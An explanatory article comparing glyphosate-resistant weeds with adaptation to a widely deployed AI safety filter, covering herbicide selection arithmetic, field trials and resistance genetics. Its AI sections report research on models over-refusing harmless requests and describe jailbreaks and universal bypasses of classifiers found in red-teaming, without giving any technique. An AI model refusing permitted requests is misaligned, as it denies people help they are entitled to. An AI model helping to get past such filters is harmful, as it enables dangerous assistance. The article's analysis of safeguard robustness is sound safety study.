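# Glyphosate-resistant weeds as a precedent for adaptation to a single AI safety filter

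## What are glyphosate resistance and an AI safety filter?

Glyphosate resistance is the inherited ability of some weeds to survive glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, sold as Roundup. It became common after 1996, when farmers in the Americas began planting crops engineered to withstand glyphosate and came to depend on it for most of their weed control. An AI safety filter stops an AI system from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A company can apply the same filter to millions of chatbot conversations, and some users look for ways past it. The comparison concerns what happens to a defence when nearly everyone relies on it and its target can change.

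Weed scientists have thirty years of field records on glyphosate resistance. The record on AI filters covers only a few years, and much of it comes from company reports and laboratory tests. The two literatures barely overlap, so any link between resistance and filters is an inference that has to start from how each works.

### How glyphosate kills a plant

Glyphosate was first made in 1950, but researchers at the American company Monsanto didn't discover that it kills plants until the early 1970s. It went on sale in 1974. It targets an enzyme (a protein that drives one chemical reaction) called 5-enolpyruvylshikimate-3-phosphate synthase, or EPSPS.

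*Thirty years of glyphosate‐resistant crops and weeds* (Alcántara‐de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how glyphosate kills plants. The enzyme EPSPS joins shikimate-3-phosphate to phosphoenolpyruvate, or PEP. Later steps turn the product into phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan, three amino acids that a plant needs to build proteins. Glyphosate is similar in shape to PEP and takes its place on the enzyme, blocking the reaction. The plant then runs short of the three amino acids and of what it makes from them, including a growth hormone and the lignin that stiffens its cell walls. A fifth or more of a plant's carbon flows through this pathway, so the damage is widespread and the cells die. Unused shikimic acid also builds up, but how much this adds to the poisoning is unclear.

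EPSPS differs very little between plant species, so glyphosate kills a wide range of annual and perennial weeds. Animals do not have the enzyme. A herbicide's "mode of action" is the biological process it disrupts, and glyphosate's is unique because no other herbicide blocks EPSPS.

The same breadth kept glyphosate out of most crop fields for two decades. No field crop tolerates it naturally, so a farmer who sprayed it over growing soybeans would have killed them along with the weeds. Farmers also couldn't treat the soil before weeds sprouted, because glyphosate binds tightly to soil and works only on plants that have already come up. They could use it to clear fields before planting and to kill weeds under fruit trees and along roads and railways. They relied on selective herbicides, which kill some kinds of plant and spare others, to control weeds among growing crops.

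### The crops that let farmers spray everywhere

Glyphosate-resistant crops went on sale in the United States in 1996. Most of them carry a bacterial form of EPSPS that glyphosate hardly affects, so the crop keeps making the amino acids it needs while the weeds around it cannot, and die. These crops let farmers spray a whole field in mid-season with one product.

Weed control became much more uniform as a result. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026) describes how farmers moved from a broad range of selective herbicides to one or two broad-spectrum ones, mostly glyphosate, supplemented by a few others. Many early users sprayed only glyphosate. As late as 2006, only 14% of the US soybean area planted with herbicide-tolerant seed received any of the four most-used herbicides after glyphosate.

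Farmers took up the seed quickly. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, herbicide-tolerant varieties covered 17% of American soybean land in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 94% in 2014. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues report that by 2015 glyphosate-resistant varieties made up around 90% of American soybean, cotton and maize. Argentine soybean growers had passed 90% by 2000, four years after they first planted the seed. The official American shares for 2025 are 96% for soybean, 93% for cotton and about 92% for maize. These shares include seed that tolerates any herbicide, and many newer seeds tolerate two or three, but Brookes notes that almost all of the new seed still tolerates glyphosate.

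Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues report that glyphosate-resistant crops covered 1.7 million hectares worldwide in 1996, 179 million in 2014 and 209.8 million in 2024, but these figures count all transgenic crops, including those engineered only against insects. AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) gives the 2024 figure as the total for all genetically modified crops. The 1996 figure comes from James (1998), *Global Review of Commercialized Transgenic Crops*, which leaves out China. An earlier survey that includes China, James (1997), *Global Status of Transgenic Crops in 1997*, puts herbicide-tolerant crops at 23% of 2.8 million hectares in 1996, or about 0.6 million hectares. Glyphosate-resistant crops covered less than that, because the figure includes crops tolerant to any herbicide. Most transgenic crops today are glyphosate-resistant, so the later totals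 overstate the area proportionally less than the first one does, and the real growth was probably steeper than the hundredfold rise in the series. More than 80% of the area is in the United States, Brazil and Argentina.

Glyphosate also spread well beyond these crops. After Monsanto's patent expired in 2000, other manufacturers entered the market and the price fell. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that farmers used glyphosate on about 477 million hectares in 2018, roughly a quarter of the world's planted area and more than twice the largest area transgenic crops have ever covered. In Europe, where farmers grow hardly any transgenic crops, glyphosate makes up about a third of herbicide use.

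### Resistance in weeds and resistance in crops

The standard definition comes from the Weed Science Society of America. WSSA (1998) defines resistance as a plant's inherited ability to survive and reproduce after a dose that normally kills the wild type, meaning the ordinary form of the species. A weed that survives because it was small and sheltered under a leaf does not count, since its seedlings will die like any others. Nor does a species that glyphosate never controlled well. The society's word for that is tolerance, a property of the whole species that no one selected or engineered. (American crop statistics use "herbicide-tolerant" more loosely, for engineered seed.)

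Under the society's definition, resistance may arise naturally or through genetic engineering, so both a soybean and the pigweed growing beside it can be called resistant. A company engineered the trait into the soybean before anyone sprayed the field. Some pigweed plants happened to carry the trait already, and after each spraying those were the plants that left seed. The comparison with AI concerns the weeds, and the engineered crop is relevant because it let farmers spray so widely.

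For a weed to be listed as resistant, *Confirming Resistance*, the guidance from the herbicide industry's resistance committee (HRAC), requires that a once-susceptible population now survive the herbicide at the recommended field rate. Researchers must grow plants from collected seed to show that the trait is heritable, and the weed must cause farmers a practical problem. Plants deliberately selected for resistance do not qualify.

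Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues report that by September 2025 the international database of herbicide-resistant weeds listed 62 glyphosate-resistant species from 31 countries. The first case of each species came from one of 16 countries. The United States accounts for nearly half of the 386 separate cases. The species count was still 62 in June 2026, according to Brookes, up from 38 in *Overview of glyphosate-resistant weeds worldwide* (2017). *The International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database* (Heap, 2026) lists 275 species resistant to at least one herbicide, and by Brookes's figures 176 of them resist the herbicides called ALS inhibitors.

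A species count is a rough measure. It depends on where scientists look and whether they report what they find. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues name five species that appear in published studies but not in the International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database. The count also doesn't rise when a known species becomes resistant in a new place, as with the barnyardgrass entry for Uruguay that the database added in July 2026. Nor does it measure the area affected. In the United States, three species, horseweed, waterhemp and Palmer amaranth, have resistant populations across most of the land under maize, cotton and soybean, according to Brookes. Resistance can also develop without glyphosate-resistant crops. The first confirmed case, a ryegrass in Australia, dates from 1996, before Australian farmers grew any of these crops.

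### The parts of an AI safety filter

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more. Developers usually add safeguards to the model in two places.

One safeguard is inside the model, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons.

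The other safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the model's answer. If the score is too high, the system blocks the exchange. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows how developers can build one. The company wrote a list of rules about what content is allowed. For example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. It then had Claude generate many example requests and answers, both allowed and disallowed, and varied their style and language. It trained the classifiers on these examples, along with ordinary harmless questions to reduce false alarms.

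Trained refusal can be weak on its own against people who are trying to defeat it. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 attack prompts, the model alone stopped 14%, while the model with classifiers stopped more than 95%. The prompts were machine-written and many used techniques already known to work, so the 14% is a poor measure of how the model handles a plain request for something dangerous.

### The threshold and its two errors

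A classifier's score is a number, often between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks. Any choice produces two kinds of error. Some harmful requests score below the threshold and get through: this is missed harm. Some harmless requests score above it, and these are false positives. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold, the rates are

- missed-harm rate = share of harmful requests with *s* < *t*
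- false-positive rate = share of harmless requests with *s* ≥ *t*

Raising *t* can only increase missed harm and reduce false positives, and lowering it does the reverse. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, no value of *t* removes both kinds of error.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measures this trade-off for a filter called Jev. With the threshold at 0.50, the system answered 17 of 720 harmful prompts (2.4%) and refused 27 of 250 legitimate ones (10.8%). The harmful prompts came from two test sets. The system answered 0.4% of the prompts in one set and 7.5% in the other, so a developer who tested only on the easier set would have thought the filter much safer than it was. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) found the same trade-off in a detector for models that handle images as well as text, and notes that an operator can move the threshold at any time without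 retraining anything.

Developers make very different trade-offs between missing harmful text and blocking harmless text. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models, the researchers' term for classifiers built to filter harmful text. Some, including LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma series, blocked harmless text far more often than they missed harmful text. PolyGuard-8B made the two errors at similar rates on users' prompts, missing 9.58% of the harmful ones and blocking 9.11% of the harmless ones.

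Error rates of that size would be intolerable in a popular product, where nearly all requests are harmless. Anthropic measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals of harmless queries with its 2025 classifiers, or 3,800 extra refusals per million. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real traffic, or 500 per million. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Jev or PolyGuard, because ordinary traffic is easier to classify than a benchmark full of borderline questions. But even small error rates affect many people at this scale, so a company cannot respond to every new attack by lowering the threshold without refusing more people who asked for nothing harmful.

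A stricter system is also not always safer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examined 21 language models and found almost no correlation (*r* = −0.032) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Twenty-one models are too few to exclude a moderate correlation, but the result fits the arithmetic above. Moving a single filter's threshold trades one error for the other, but filters can also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

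### Bypasses

A bypass, more commonly called a jailbreak, is an input that gets an AI system to give harmful help despite the filter. Unlike an ordinary miss, it is found by someone looking for a way past the filter. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that no AI system then on the market had perfectly robust defences.

Developers worry most about the universal bypass, a single technique that opens a whole class of forbidden requests. It spares attackers from having to find a new trick for each question, and anyone who learns of it can use it until the filter changes. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a strict test in which it invited outsiders to red-team a prototype filter, meaning to attack it with permission in order to find its weaknesses. The company drew up ten forbidden questions and counted a bypass as universal only if the same technique drew detailed answers to all ten.

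Anthropic designed its 2026 system to screen all of a model's traffic, so a technique that gets past the filter for one user may well get past it for the next, much as a pigweed that survives glyphosate on one farm will survive it on the neighbour's. Whether the history of glyphosate is a useful precedent depends on two questions. The first is whether using the same defence everywhere speeds up adaptation to it. The second is whether the adaptation works by the same process, since people can invent and copy techniques for getting past a filter, while weeds can only inherit resistance.

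## How does spraying one herbicide make resistant weeds common?

A weed population can become resistant to glyphosate through natural selection among the plants already in the field, without the herbicide changing any individual plant. A short calculation shows roughly how fast this can happen.

### Selection from one season to the next

Some plants can survive a herbicide before anyone has sprayed it. The clearest evidence concerns herbicides other than glyphosate. *Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass* cites tests on ryegrass populations that had never been treated, in which about 1 plant in 10,000 resisted the herbicide sulfometuron-methyl. *DNA Analysis of Herbarium Specimens of the Grass Weed Alopecurus myosuroides* examined 685 dried specimens of blackgrass, a weed of cereal fields, and found one with a mutation that protects against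 ACCase inhibitors, a group of grass-killing herbicides. That plant was collected nearly a hundred years before herbicides came into use. One plant is too few to estimate a frequency from, but it proves that the mutation can arise without the herbicide. A mutation that persists in an unsprayed population probably does its carrier little harm.

When a farmer sprays, most of the susceptible plants die before they set seed. The resistant plants survive, with fewer neighbours competing for light, water and nutrients. They then drop their seed, as do the few susceptible plants that the spray missed. Resistant plants therefore make up a larger share of the next year's weeds, even though none is more resistant than its parents. Spraying the same herbicide again raises the share further. *Non-Target-Site Resistance to Herbicides* lists traits that help a weed keep that share high: heavy seed production,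 good germination, a long season of emergence, and long-lived seed that travels far.

### How fast the resistant share grows

A field cannot become resistant unless it contains a resistant plant. Let *f* be the share of plants that are resistant before any spraying and *N* the number of plants. The chance that none of them is resistant is (1 − *f*)^*N*, which for a small *f* is almost exactly exp(−*Nf*). The chance of at least one resistant plant is therefore

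1 − exp(−*Nf*)

For glyphosate, Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues cite an early estimate of about 5 in 100 million for resistant forms of the EPSPS gene. Suppose 100 weed seedlings come up on each square metre, or a million on each hectare. One hectare then has a 5% chance of containing a resistant plant, 20 hectares have a 63% chance, and 100 hectares have a 99% chance. A large farm is therefore almost certain to contain a resistant plant, even though researchers would almost never find one in a trial plot.

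The speed of the takeover depends on two more numbers. The kill rate *k* is the share of susceptible plants that the spray kills. The fitness cost *c* is the share of its seed that a resistant plant forgoes because of the trait. In each generation all the resistant plants survive and leave 1 − *c* as much seed each as a susceptible survivor, while only 1 − *k* of the susceptible plants survive. The odds of resistance, meaning the number of resistant plants for each susceptible one, are therefore multiplied each generation by

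(1 − *c*) / (1 − *k*)

This ratio measures selection pressure, or how much better one variant does than another under a given treatment. With a kill rate of 95% and no fitness cost, it is 1/0.05, or 20. Starting from 5 in 100 million, resistant plants reach half the population after ln(20,000,000)/ln(20) generations, or about 5.6. Most of these weeds are annuals, so a generation is usually a year.

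Suppose that a fifth of the weeds escape the spray every year. Biologists call this untreated part of the population a refuge. The share of susceptible plants that survive rises from 5% to 20% + (80% × 5%), or 24%. The odds now grow by a factor of only 4.2 each generation, and resistant plants need about 11.8 generations to make up half the population.

| Sprayings so far | Resistant share, whole field sprayed | Share of weeds the next spray kills, whole field sprayed | Resistant share, 20% unsprayed |
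|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 million | 95% | 1 in 20 million |
| 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 95% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 4 | 0.8% | 94% | 1 in 66,000 |
| 5 | 14% | 82% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 6 | 76% | 23% | 1 in 3,800 |
| 12 | almost 100% | almost none | 58% |

In the fully sprayed field, the herbicide works as well as ever for four years, so the farmer has no reason to worry. Two years later, it kills less than a quarter of the weeds. Resistance grows twentyfold a year throughout, but it starts so low that nobody could see it during the first four years by looking at the field.

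Resistance spreads faster when the herbicide is more effective. Resistant plants reach half the population in 3.7 generations if the herbicide kills 99% of susceptible plants, and in 10.4 if it kills 80%. When every weed is sprayed, producing 30% less seed slows resistant plants only slightly, from 5.6 generations to 6.4, because nearly all their competitors are dead. When a fifth of the weeds are unsprayed, the same reduction in seed adds almost four generations, for a total of 15.7.

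The drawback of the refuge is that nearly five times as many susceptible weeds survive in the early years. It also works only if seed or pollen from the unsprayed plants mixes with the rest, so an untreated field too far away for that would not slow resistance in the sprayed one.

Farmers used glyphosate for 22 years before researchers confirmed a resistant weed, perhaps partly because some weeds went unsprayed. Until farmers could spray it over growing crops, most weeds that came up after planting escaped it. Other herbicides killed many of those weeds, but they killed glyphosate-resistant plants as readily as the rest. If half of the weeds escaped glyphosate each year, the formula gives 26 generations instead of 5.6. One half is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how much could change once farmers could spray in mid-season.

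### What the arithmetic leaves out

Many weed seeds lie in the soil for years before they sprout. In the first seasons of spraying, nearly all of this stored seed is susceptible, so it dilutes resistance in each new generation, much as a refuge would. Leaving stored seed out makes the model overestimate how fast resistance spreads. Once resistance is common, stored seed prolongs it, because resistant seed in the soil can keep sprouting long after a farmer has changed herbicide.

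The model also treats each plant as either resistant or not. Most plants carry two copies of each gene, and while a resistance gene is rare, it is nearly always paired with an ordinary copy. If one resistant copy gives only partial protection, the spray kills some of the carriers and resistance rises more slowly than the formula predicts. *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles* includes this partial protection, and also allows plants with one resistant copy to suffer only part of the loss of fitness. The delay should be shorter in weeds that fertilise themselves, since these produce offspring with two resistant copies within a generation or two.

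Migration can slow or speed the spread of resistance. Pollen and seed from unsprayed land slow it by bringing in susceptibility, while seed from a resistant field next door can introduce resistance years before it would have arisen locally. When every farm in a district relies on the same herbicide, incoming pollen and seed become steadily more likely to carry resistance.

The estimate of 5 in 100 million covers only changes to the enzyme EPSPS. Some weeds survive by keeping glyphosate away from the enzyme, so more plants start with some protection than the estimate implies, which speeds up the first response to spraying. However, most single traits protect only weakly, and Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues conclude that the weakness of single changes to EPSPS delayed strong resistance. The model leaves out this slow build-up because it assumes that a resistant plant survives every spraying.

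Chance also matters, because a real field contains either some resistant plants or none, while the odds formula treats the resistant share as a smooth quantity. *An individual‐based model of seed‐ and rhizome‐propagated perennial plant species* simulated johnsongrass, a perennial weed, in Argentine soybean. With glyphosate as the only herbicide and 2 resistant plants in 10 million at the start, resistance evolved in 8% of the runs. With ACCase inhibitors instead, it evolved in 0.3%, and weeds stayed scarce for at least 30 years in the remaining runs. The researchers then raised the starting frequency of the resistance gene a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, which could represent seed or underground stems arriving from resistant neighbours. This made resistance to the ACCase inhibitors 80 times as likely. A single field can therefore go decades without resistance, but a farming region contains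 so many fields that resistance will evolve in some of them.

The formula is reasonably accurate where the starting frequency is known to be high. If 1 plant in 10,000 is resistant, as in the untreated ryegrass, the formula predicts that a 95% kill rate will make half the population resistant in 3.1 generations. *Standing genetic variation* cites studies in which grass weeds adapted to herbicides in as few as three or four generations.

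### Twenty-five years of field trials

American and Canadian universities test herbicides every year on carefully managed plots and rate how well each treatment controls common weeds. In *The silver bullet that wasn't*, Landau, Bradley and colleagues (2023) combined ratings from 24 institutions for 1996 to 2021 into a database of nearly 8 million observations. They selected trials that tested glyphosate every year, alone or after another herbicide, on seven troublesome weeds of maize and soybean: common ragweed, giant ragweed, horseweed, lambsquarters, Palmer amaranth, velvetleaf and waterhemp. These trials came from 11 institutions in nine US states and one Canadian province. They then fitted trends to the average rating for each weed and to how widely the ratings varied.

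Used alone, glyphosate became less effective against all seven weeds. The University of Illinois' news account of the study, also titled *The silver bullet that wasn't*, reports that most of the weeds showed signs of adaptation within two to three years. Control declined linearly, by up to 31.6% per decade. In the mid-1990s, glyphosate gave nearly complete control of a given weed in most plots. Later control ratings were often below 50%, and some were below 30%.

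The straight-line decline in the trials is compatible with the sudden collapse in the table, because the table follows one field and the trials average many. If control collapses in different years in different fields, the average falls gradually and the ratings become more scattered, since some fields still have good control and others have almost none. Landau and colleagues found that the scatter did increase.

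The early start is harder to reconcile with the model. From 1 in 20 million, three sprayings raise the resistant share to only 1 in 2,500, far too few plants to lower anyone's rating. Yet resistance has sometimes appeared that quickly. *Evolution and spread of glyphosate resistance in Conyza canadensis in California* (Okada, Hanson and colleagues, 2013) cites a soybean field in Delaware where resistant horseweed turned up after three years of repeated glyphosate use. For resistant plants to make up half of a population after three sprayings, about 1 in 8,000 would have to be resistant at the start. Either resistant plants were much more common in some places than the early estimate suggested, perhaps because farmers had already sprayed glyphosate before planting, or the weeds were changing in other ways too.

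No one has confirmed glyphosate resistance in velvetleaf or lambsquarters anywhere in the world, according to the University of Illinois, yet glyphosate's control of both declined in the trials, as it did for the other five weeds. Landau suggests that spraying, or the changing climate over the same years, may have favoured plants with larger leaves or earlier emergence, either of which could help a weed survive. The trials measured only how well glyphosate worked, so they cannot separate these causes. The seven weeds were also selected from the worst, so we can infer little from the decline about the many species that glyphosate still controls. The trials do show that glyphosate worked almost everywhere in 1996 but became unreliable against major weeds within a decade or two.

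Weed control declined much more slowly in trial plots that first received a pre-emergence herbicide, which farmers apply before the weeds come up. As long as this herbicide was effective against the weed in question, the loss of control was at most 4.4% per decade. The ratings can't show whether the extra herbicide slowed the evolution of resistance, because a pre-emergence herbicide kills many weeds, glyphosate-resistant or not, before glyphosate reaches them. A plot full of glyphosate-resistant waterhemp could still get a good rating if the first herbicide killed most of it. The trials show that the combination kept controlling weeds, but measuring its effect on resistance would take repeated tests of the surviving plants. Aaron Hager, who co-wrote the study, had recommended a full-rate pre-emergence herbicide in 2008 as a way to avoid glyphosate resistance, but farmers largely ignored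 his advice.

### The count of new resistant species

Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues used the international weed database to count species when they were first reported resistant to glyphosate anywhere in the world. They found an average of 0.5 new species a year from 1996 to 2003, 3.1 a year from 2004 to 2019, and 1.2 a year from 2020 to 2025. They attribute the slow start to a lag in evolution and perhaps to weak detection, and the later acceleration to the spread of glyphosate-resistant crops and the selection pressure that came with it. The table above also suggests that reports would lag, since farmers notice resistance only when it is already common.

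The slowdown in first reports of resistant species after 2020 may reflect a shortage of candidates. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues argue that most of the species able to evolve resistance have already done so after decades of exposure. Reports of all cases, including known species in new places, have also fallen, from an average of 23.3 a year between 2005 and 2017, with a peak of 36 in 2010, to 8.8 a year between 2018 and 2025. A shortage of new species cannot explain this second decline. Better management may account for some of it, but monitoring has also changed, and scientists have less reason to report more cases in species already known to be resistant, such as horseweed.

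The area of infested land is a better guide, and in Brazil it grew in the same years in which the number of new reports fell. The database has two entries for Brazilian sourgrass, a perennial weed, one for resistance to glyphosate and one for resistance to both glyphosate and ACCase inhibitors, but national surveys have documented more than 2,500 glyphosate-resistant populations. According to monitoring by Embrapa, the country's public agricultural research corporation, resistant sourgrass spread from almost no land in 2008 to 18.7 million hectares in 2025. Resistant goosegrass spread rapidly after 2019 and reached 8.6 million hectares, and resistant pigweeds went from 0.1 million hectares in 2017 to 4.2 million in 2025. Of the main resistant weeds, only ryegrass shows signs of levelling off, at 4.8 million hectares. Resistant weeds of all kinds now affect at least 26 million hectares, about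 55% of Brazil's grain land. These areas are estimates, and infested land may hold anything from scattered patches to dense stands.

### One origin or many

Resistant weeds that appear in a new district may have evolved there or arrived as seed. If resistance arises once and spreads, farmers can hold it back by containing the seed. But if it arises independently wherever they spray the herbicide heavily enough, they also have to reduce the selection pressure, because resistant plants can evolve in a field that no resistant seed has reached.

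Geneticists can use the DNA around a resistance gene to tell whether the gene arose once and spread or arose separately in several plants. A gene that arises once and spreads quickly carries the neighbouring stretch of chromosome with it, so resistant plants in different fields share nearly the same stretch. If the gene arises in several unrelated plants, their descendants carry several different stretches.

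Kreiner, Giacomini and colleagues (2019) used this method on waterhemp in *Multiple modes of convergent adaptation in the spread of glyphosate-resistant Amaranthus tuberculatus*. They sequenced the genomes of 163 plants from 19 farm fields in Missouri, Illinois and two parts of Ontario, where resistance had appeared more recently. Most of the resistant plants had extra copies of the EPSPS gene, so the researchers compared the pattern of copying along a million DNA letters around it. A correlation close to 1 between two plants' patterns suggests that they inherited the copies from the same ancestor.

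On Walpole Island in Ontario, the average correlation was 0.95, which points to a single origin. Among all the Midwestern plants it was only 0.47, which suggests several origins. Within three individual Midwestern populations the correlation was 0.93 or higher, as if one resistant plant had founded each. Within three others it was between 0.66 and 0.75, which suggests more than one origin in the same population.

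Resistance in Essex County, also in Ontario, had a different origin from resistance on Walpole Island. Essex waterhemp carried several versions of the copied region, with an average correlation of 0.56, and almost its entire genome matched that of plants from Missouri. Kreiner and colleagues conclude that resistant plants came from the Midwest, probably as seed carried by farm machinery or animals, and either founded the Essex population or replaced a susceptible one. On Walpole Island, most of the ancestry was local and resistance evolved separately from that in the Midwestern and Essex samples, though it may have begun in a nearby population that no one sampled. The researchers collected seed from fields where weed control was failing, so their figures for how common resistance was, between 13% and 88% of plants in a field, do not represent ordinary farms. This bias matters much less for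 tracing where the resistance came from.

Resistance also seems to have arisen more than once in California horseweed, though the evidence is less direct. In 2010, Okada and colleagues sampled 42 populations in and around the Central Valley, mostly in orchards and vineyards, and sprayed seedlings from 38 of them with glyphosate at the recommended rate. Average survival was 7% for populations from the north of the valley, 68% for those from the centre and 88% for those from the south. The gene responsible was unknown, so the researchers traced ancestry with 12 genetic markers unrelated to resistance. This works well in horseweed because it mostly fertilises itself, so a family line can stay almost unchanged for generations. The highly resistant populations belonged mainly to three separate genetic groups, which implies at least three origins. Simulations also favoured separate origins, with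 a probability of 98% or more in each of three tests on distinct lines. Two further tests, on lines that looked like crosses, favoured recent interbreeding, so pollen may have spread resistance as well.

Much of the resistance clearly spread by seed. One horseweed plant can produce more than 200,000 seeds. Most land within 100 metres, but some can travel as far as 122 kilometres. A single genetic line accounted for 159 of the 1,300 plants tested and appeared in 15 populations.

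Okada and colleagues also estimated that the resistant lines began to multiply 14 to 31 generations before the sampling, or between about 1979 and 1996. The first confirmed case in California dates from 2005. The margins of error are wide, but a gap of many years fits the arithmetic for a trait that starts out very rare. The researchers think varied weed control methods kept resistant plants scarce until 2004, when the state restricted other herbicides in areas with vulnerable groundwater and growers turned more to glyphosate.

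In support of this, they found that resistance was more common in counties with more protected land (*r* = 0.63). The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the most resistant populations were close together in the south, so seed blowing between neighbouring counties could produce a similar pattern. There were also exceptions. An almond orchard in Stanislaus County, which has 1,219 square kilometres of protected land, had only 4% resistant plants, while a vineyard in Kern County, which has 42 square kilometres, had 98%.

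The pattern is mostly the same for other herbicides and other weeds. *The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance* reviewed the relatively few genetic studies of herbicide resistance and found that they largely support multiple origins. The formula for the first resistant plant suggests why. If 5 in 100 million weeds are resistant and each hectare has a million weeds, 1 million hectares would contain about 50,000 resistant plants before anyone sprayed. Even if most of those plants died without descendants, resistance would still have many independent origins.

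People have also moved resistant weeds much farther than wind could. Researchers first found resistant johnsongrass in Argentina in the northern province of Salta, and it soon appeared across the north and centre of the country. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues attribute this rapid spread largely to a single grower who took contaminated machinery from north to south. Palmer amaranth with extra EPSPS copies has turned up in South America, Europe and Asia, probably carried from the United States in shipments of soybean and maize or on machinery.

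From cases like these, Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues argue that keeping out contaminated seed and equipment may protect new areas better than local resistance management alone, particularly early on. Their argument is persuasive for a country or district that resistant plants have not yet reached, but this approach would have helped less in the Midwest or the Central Valley, where resistance arose several times within the region. Okada and colleagues recommend that growers there work together to reduce both seed movement and selection pressure, and Kreiner and colleagues also call for regional seed containment alongside local weed control.

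## Why did the forecast that weeds would not adapt fail?

Glyphosate resistance has evolved many times in many places, yet in the mid-1990s some scientists expected it to be extremely rare. *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* (Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues, 1997) argued for this view just as the first glyphosate-resistant crops were reaching farmers. All four authors worked for Monsanto, which developed both the herbicide and the crops. They had a commercial interest in the conclusion, but Monsanto also had long experience trying to make plants survive glyphosate.

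### The case for low risk

Bradshaw and colleagues thought that ordinary spraying was unlikely to produce resistant weeds. Farmers had used glyphosate heavily for two decades without a verified case of resistance in the field, and few plant species resist it naturally. Even in the laboratory, researchers had only limited success when they deliberately tried to produce resistance by exposing whole plants and cultured cells to glyphosate and by causing mutations.

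Monsanto's work on glyphosate-resistant crops seemed to support the forecast that weeds would not adapt. Glyphosate blocks the enzyme EPSPS by taking the place of PEP, so a change that keeps glyphosate out is likely to hinder PEP as well. A weed with such a change might survive less well than its neighbours. Monsanto had needed complex manipulations to make a crop that resisted glyphosate and still grew normally, and the paper argues that these were unlikely to occur in nature.

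Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues list several other reasons for confidence at the time. The estimated frequency of resistant forms of the EPSPS gene was only 5 in 100 million. Plants break down little glyphosate. Glyphosate also has no lasting effect in soil, so weeds that sprout after spraying escape it. Monsanto assumed that a version of EPSPS that worked well and strongly resisted glyphosate would need simultaneous changes in more than one codon (a set of three DNA letters that specifies an amino acid), which its scientists considered extremely unlikely.

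Several of these premises were true. The mistakes were mostly in what the forecasters concluded from them.

### What a clean record could show

Twenty years without a resistant weed is weaker evidence than it sounds, because resistance is too rare to notice for most of the time it is spreading. If half of the weeds escaped glyphosate each year, as in the earlier illustration, resistant plants would make up only about 2% of the population after 20 seasons. The farmer would see nothing wrong, but half the field would be resistant about six years later. Similarly, a red-teaming exercise that finds no universal bypass of an AI filter does not prove that none exists.

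The record also came from before the new crops, when farmers used glyphosate differently. Many sprayed it before sowing, and any weed that survived the spray also had to survive soil disturbance at sowing and selective herbicides afterwards. These would have killed many resistant plants before anyone noticed them. With the new crops, farmers dropped most of those later treatments, so the old record could not show what would happen next.

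Other evidence pointed towards adaptation, and some of it was in the forecast's reference list. Papers from the 1980s had described strains of field bindweed, a common weed, that differed in their susceptibility to glyphosate, and had studied how these differences were inherited. A herbicide's lack of lasting activity in soil also did not guarantee that weeds would stay susceptible to it. Paraquat has little effect once it reaches the soil, but researchers had already reported paraquat-resistant hare barley in 1991.

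### The first resistant weeds

The forecast was out of date by the time it appeared. In 1996, researchers at Charles Sturt University in Australia reported glyphosate resistance in rigid ryegrass, a grass weed. News reports from the time describe a paddock near Echuca, in northern Victoria, which a farmer had sprayed ten times in 15 years. Some of the ryegrass survived almost five times the recommended dose. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues also place the first case in Victoria, while *Overview of glyphosate-resistant weeds worldwide* places it in an apple orchard. Later accounts may have merged two early finds. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the 1996 conference paper on resistant ryegrass, but they still state in their abstract that there were no verified cases in the field.

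In 2000, only four years after Monsanto's glyphosate-resistant Roundup Ready soybean went on sale, researchers confirmed resistant horseweed in Delaware. Iowa State University Extension's *Status and concerns for glyphosate resistance* identifies horseweed as the first weed to develop resistance in that crop. It also lists early cases in Italian ryegrass in Chile and goosegrass in Malaysia, so several unrelated species on different continents had adapted within a few years of one another.

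The ryegrass and horseweed were a particular problem for the forecast, much of which concerned how hard it would be to change the enzyme EPSPS. The resistant plants that researchers examined did not depend on such a change. *Evolved glyphosate resistance in plants*, a 2006 review, reports that resistant ryegrass from Australia and resistant horseweed from the United States moved less glyphosate to their growing points. This is non-target-site resistance, in which a plant keeps the herbicide away from the enzyme. In target-site resistance, the enzyme itself changes or the plant makes more of it.

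### The Arabidopsis test

Some researchers still hoped to measure the risk in the laboratory. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues discuss an experiment by Jander and colleagues (2003) on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that geneticists often study. Jander's team caused mutations with a chemical and looked for plants that could survive any of three herbicides. Resistance to chlorsulfuron and imazethapyr, both ALS inhibitors, appeared at a rate of about 1 in 31,000. No plant resisted the third herbicide, glyphosate.

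A single mutation can protect a plant from ALS inhibitors, and the test comparing herbicides was evidence that an equally effective change to EPSPS is much rarer. Field records support this, since far more species resist ALS inhibitors than glyphosate.

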